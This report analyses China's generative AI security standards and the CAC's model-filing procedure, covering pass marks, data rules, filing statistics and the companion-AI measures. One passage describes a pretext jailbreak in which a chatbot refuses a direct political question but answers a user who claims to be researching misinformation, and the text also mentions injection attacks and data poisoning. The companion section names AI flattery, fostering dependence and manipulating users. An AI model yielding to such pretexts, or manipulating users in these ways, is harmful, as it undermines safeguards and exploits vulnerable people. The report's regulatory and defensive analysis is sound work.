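A score close to the pass mark is uncertain because it depends on which questions are drawn. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that users might ask, a score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88.1 to 91.9 percent. On the same assumption, a chatbot with a true rate of 89 percent would pass a single test about one time in six. The standard does not limit how often a company may draw a new sample and repeat the test.

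### The companion standards

Two other recommended standards, which also took effect on 1 November 2025, give more detail on data and annotation. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) repeats the 5 percent limit and the 96 and 98 percent tests. It requires companies to record the web address or supplier of each item, and recommends checks for "poisoned" data that an attacker has planted to damage the model.

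The standard requires each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as images or text in one language. This rule is hard to follow literally because it would limit each type to 100 sources, and a model's text may come from many thousands of websites. Companies presumably treat a large collection of web pages as one source.

SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025) covers the people and tools that produce example answers or rank a model's answers for training. This work can teach the model either to do tasks or to respond safely. For safety training, the standard recommends at least 200 examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. If more than 5 percent of a batch's safety examples fail the safety check, the company must discard the batch.

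The final standard recommends that safety work make up 3 percent of all annotations, down from the minimum of 30 percent that Bit Wise reported in the draft.

The public had trouble finding these texts. TC260 posted the 2025 standard on its website on 30 June 2025, two months after it was issued. CSET (2025) had not found a public full text of either companion standard by 19 December, seven weeks after both took effect.

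### What the tests miss

The tests have no pass mark for individual risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 100 on the five commercial risks, so about 50 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot that failed all 50 could still score 95 percent overall, and the refusal tests don't cover those risks. The bank must include every language and medium a service supports, but its minimum size stays at 2,000, so a service in ten languages could have 200 questions in each.

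The company also writes the questions, draws the samples and marks the answers. It may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost no company does. The authorities run their own tests before they approve a service, which limits what a company can gain from an easy question bank.

The most serious gap is in testing how a model responds to users who try to trick it. Bit Wise points out that the tests use plain questions and answers and do not require "red teaming", in which testers deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot refuses a direct question about the Tiananmen protests but answers when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise notes that commercial Chinese chatbots resist such simple tricks, but a company could meet every pass mark without knowing whether its own chatbot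 does.

The standard deals with this problem mainly while the service is running. Clause 5.3 requires providers to monitor inputs continuously for attacks, including "injection attacks", which hide instructions in the input. Clause 6.5 requires them to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. These duties can stop attacks that a test before launch would have missed, but they have no numerical target. TC260's method for assessing clause 5.3 is to read the provider's documents and check whether it has a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs.

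The 2025 standard mentions a bank of questions that can make "the target model" produce risky output, which comes closer to red teaming, but only as an example of what a company might use in training. The company can choose another method. GB/T 45652 goes further and requires providers to make it less likely that users can induce risky content. But assessors check that duty by the same sampling of training data, so they never have to try to induce risky content themselves.

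## How voluntary standards gain force: model filing and the views of outside analysts

A company that ignores the 2025 standard breaks no law, but it still has to get its public chatbot through the CAC's filing procedure. Article 17 of the Interim Measures only refers providers to the existing algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC added a second, much more demanding procedure, which Chinese lawyers call large-model filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, is the fullest English account. It draws on official documents and on interviews, held between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points.

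### From algorithm filing to publication

In 2024 the procedure usually ran as follows:

1. The company files its algorithm in the ordinary registry, which is largely a formality. Most generative models enter it under the deep synthesis provisions. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as a technical supporter for its business products.
2. If the product is for the public, large-model filing follows. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company starts it or waits for a request from the CAC.
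3. The company submits a security self-assessment report, the model's service agreement, its annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It sets up test accounts so that the provincial internet regulator can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had hired outside agencies for this work, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.
5. If the officials are not satisfied with the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
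6. Once they accept the filing, the provincial regulator publishes it and the CAC adds it to a national list.

Contact continues after launch, much as it does between the CAC and ordinary online platforms.

The steps that make this procedure demanding do not appear in Article 17. In summer 2023 some lawyers called the procedure "security assessment 2.0" because the authorities were falling back on the 2018 assessment rules, which also involve the police. That arrangement was temporary, and the CAC now runs large-model filing alone. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

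Practice also varied. Some sources said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said that they only forward the paperwork to Beijing. Industry insiders reported that officials sometimes applied the procedure to products meant only for businesses.

A company can't formally fail the filing process; it adjusts the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024 and estimated that about 45 percent had completed filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

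### Why the standard is necessary in practice but not sufficient

Three of the five documents follow TC260's text closely: the annotation rules, the keyword list and the test questions. The self-assessment report presumably does too, since it would give the results of tests set out in the standard. A company could lawfully prepare all of this by its own method, but it would then have to persuade officials who can compare its work with TC260's figures.

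Bit Wise calls compliance a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for approval. The claim that it is necessary is an inference from the paperwork, because refusals are not published and there is no known case of the CAC rejecting a model for missing a pass mark. The evidence that it is not sufficient is more direct, because the authorities also run their own tests. They do not publish what these tests cover, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected politically sensitive and other prohibited content to be the priority.

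Companies also seem to need to exceed the standard's minimums. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services for generative AI, reported that provincial regulators often demand more than the standard does. It recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions rather than the official minimum of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, rather than 95 percent, on questions the model should refuse. NetEase has a commercial reason to make the requirements look strict, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

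The officials can check some parts of the standard much better than others. With a test account, they can see how a model answers, but not what its developer trained it on. For training data they depend largely on the company's own documents, so the lawyers who doubted that regulators could enforce the rules on data sources had good reason. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing whom Bit Wise cites, argued that a company could train on non-compliant data and hide it.

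CSET wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how far Chinese companies would heed the standards in their rush to develop new models. Neglect is more plausible for the rules on data than for those on models' answers, which officials can test before launch. CSET also described the late release of the final texts as a step backward in transparency. The delay also matters for compliance, because companies that helped draft a standard know what it contains, while a start-up that was not involved may not.

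There is some evidence that large companies take the requirements seriously. A white paper Alibaba published in February 2024 describes the company's content controls in roughly the same order as the standard, from training data to deployment. But the paper is Alibaba's own account, and it doesn't give its models' scores.

By July 2026, a CAC campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals don't separate missing filings from other violations, and they don't measure compliance with TC260's tests.

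### How outside analysts came to the standards

Early English-language analysis focused on the regulations. In April 2023 DigiChina published a translation of the CAC's draft rules on generative AI and a forum of specialists' reactions, Webster and Toner's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* Several contributors discussed clauses that TC260 later tried to make measurable. Helen Toner of CSET called the training data requirements demanding and vague, and expected Chinese developers to struggle to assemble datasets large enough to compete. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, noted that the draft required "true" content but did not make clear whether an incomplete answer would count.

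Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, predicted that keyword censorship would not work for generative models. Six months later, TC260's draft still required a large keyword library, but combined it with classifiers and banks of test questions.

DigiChina's work on the three regulations covers the CAC's texts, not TC260's AI documents. It translated both the draft and the final recommendation provisions, so English readers can compare them. CSET has been the main translator of the generative AI standards.

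Sheehan moved from analyzing the regulations to analyzing the standards over about ten months. At the DigiChina forum, Sheehan observed that the new draft covered almost the same applications as the deep synthesis provisions, which had taken effect only three months earlier. This overlap showed the weakness of writing a separate regulation for each application, though the approach also let the CAC work quickly by reusing tools such as the algorithm filing.

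Sheehan developed this into a general account in July 2023. He called China's regulations "vertical", because each covered a particular group of applications, and "iterative", because the CAC issued a new one whenever the last proved inadequate. He described the registry as "scaffolding" for later rules. Some companies had already made more than five filings for a single app, because each algorithm required its own. The paper mentions standards only in passing. It came out on 10 July, the day the seven bodies issued the final Interim Measures, so it analysed the April draft. TC260 published its own first draft three months later.

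When that draft appeared in October, Sheehan alerted MIT Technology Review to it. Sheehan told the magazine that the draft gave companies "a rubric or a playbook" for complying with a regulation full of vague requirements, according to AIPressRoom's repost of the article.

On 27 February 2024, two days before TC260 issued the final technical document, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that regulators had begun to treat filing "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The process started as an informal exchange between officials and companies, and the draft standard then set out specific tests for a model to pass before filing.

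If Sheehan is right, TC260 was both adding detail to the Interim Measures and writing down expectations that had already emerged from the CAC's dealings with companies. The usual account, in which a standard follows a regulation, leaves out this intermediate stage.

### The 4 percent and 5 percent limits

Sheehan's 2024 paper says the draft would require each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content. Geopolitechs, describing the same draft, reports a limit of 5 percent. Both figures appear in the draft, but they apply to different checks.

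The 5 percent limit applies to a single source, while the later manual check of the combined data allows up to 4 percent bad items. Sheehan's wording is slightly imprecise, since exactly 4 percent is allowed and the check covers the combined data rather than each dataset separately.

The 2024 technical document used different definitions for its source limit and its sampling test. According to Bit Wise, the source limit referred to 11 types of "illegal" and nine types of "unhealthy" information in an earlier CAC regulation, while the sampling test used TC260's own list of 31 risks. The May 2024 draft used TC260's list for both.

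### A registration or a licence?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reads the procedure differently from Sheehan. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, she says lawyers have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, "instead of obtaining a license before launching public services".

The two disagree mainly about whether the approval requirement lasted. Zhang accepted that the first companies had needed approval but described a relaxation since late 2023, based on interviews that December.

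The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise several months later largely support Sheehan on public chatbots and image generators. Officials still tested models before launch and could keep them offline. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but the article's evidence comes from people with direct experience of filing. Zhang's reading holds for the ordinary algorithm filing, which remained light. Practice also differed between companies and changed within months, so Zhang's interviewees may have accurately described what their own clients went through.

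In 2024, large-model filing was in effect a licensing requirement for most services offered to the public. It lacked the published criteria and recorded refusals one might expect of a formal licensing system, though TC260's text came closest to providing such criteria.

The procedure has since handled far more services and gained a lighter track:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
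|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The newest totals come from its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The August and June figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions from the totals gives the 2024 figures.

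The right-hand column counts applications that directly call a model that has already completed filing, for example through a programming interface. Their developers register with the local internet regulator instead of filing nationally. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering full checks for high-risk models only. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. Local registration serves the same purpose, though it separates services by whose model they use rather than by risk.

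This lighter track resembles what Zhang described, and by October 2026 it accounted for 43 percent of all entries. But each of these applications depends on a model that has been through the heavier procedure, so the CAC still has control one step up the supply chain. The totals don't show whether that procedure has become easier or officials have just become faster at it.

Applications already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. The CAC has also begun to list models that run on phones, with seven filings in July and August 2026 and three more in September and October. Apple Intelligence was among the seven, according to a headline in Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), so the procedure is open to at least some foreign companies' products.

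### Companions and agents

Since 2025, sometimes the standard has come first and sometimes the regulation. The mandatory labelling standard of February 2025 is dated two weeks before the measures it supports. For human-like AI companions, the regulation came first. The CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, according to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation (2026), and the measures took effect on 15 July. That day Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of CESI, which runs TC260's secretariat, named supporting standards as a next step, as Guo Qian (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. In the Legal Daily article *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* of 26 November, Ma Yufei (2026) was still discussing how standards could put the measures into practice. For agents, the CAC had already proposed its mandatory standard by spring 2026.

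The companion measures also depart from the usual practice of leaving details to standards, because they set a numerical threshold themselves. A service with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator, according to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. The older "public opinion" test has no minimum number of users.

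Other duties in the measures will be hard to express in numbers, such as the bans on flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. Ma argues that these harms depend on the strength, frequency and timing of a companion's responses and on what it remembers about the user, so officials cannot find them by checking replies one at a time. TC260's question banks for generative AI check replies this way, so a companion could pass every test while making a lonely user steadily more dependent on it. Ma also asks whether a standard should address the developer of the underlying model, the company that fine-tunes it, the operator or the device maker.

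In Legal Daily's interview with legal experts on companion robots (2026), Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, similarly calls for more detailed standards, liability rules and enforcement. The CAC accepted the filing of one companion service in September or October 2026, so officials were already judging such products, as they had judged chatbots in 2023, while experts were still discussing what the tests should be.
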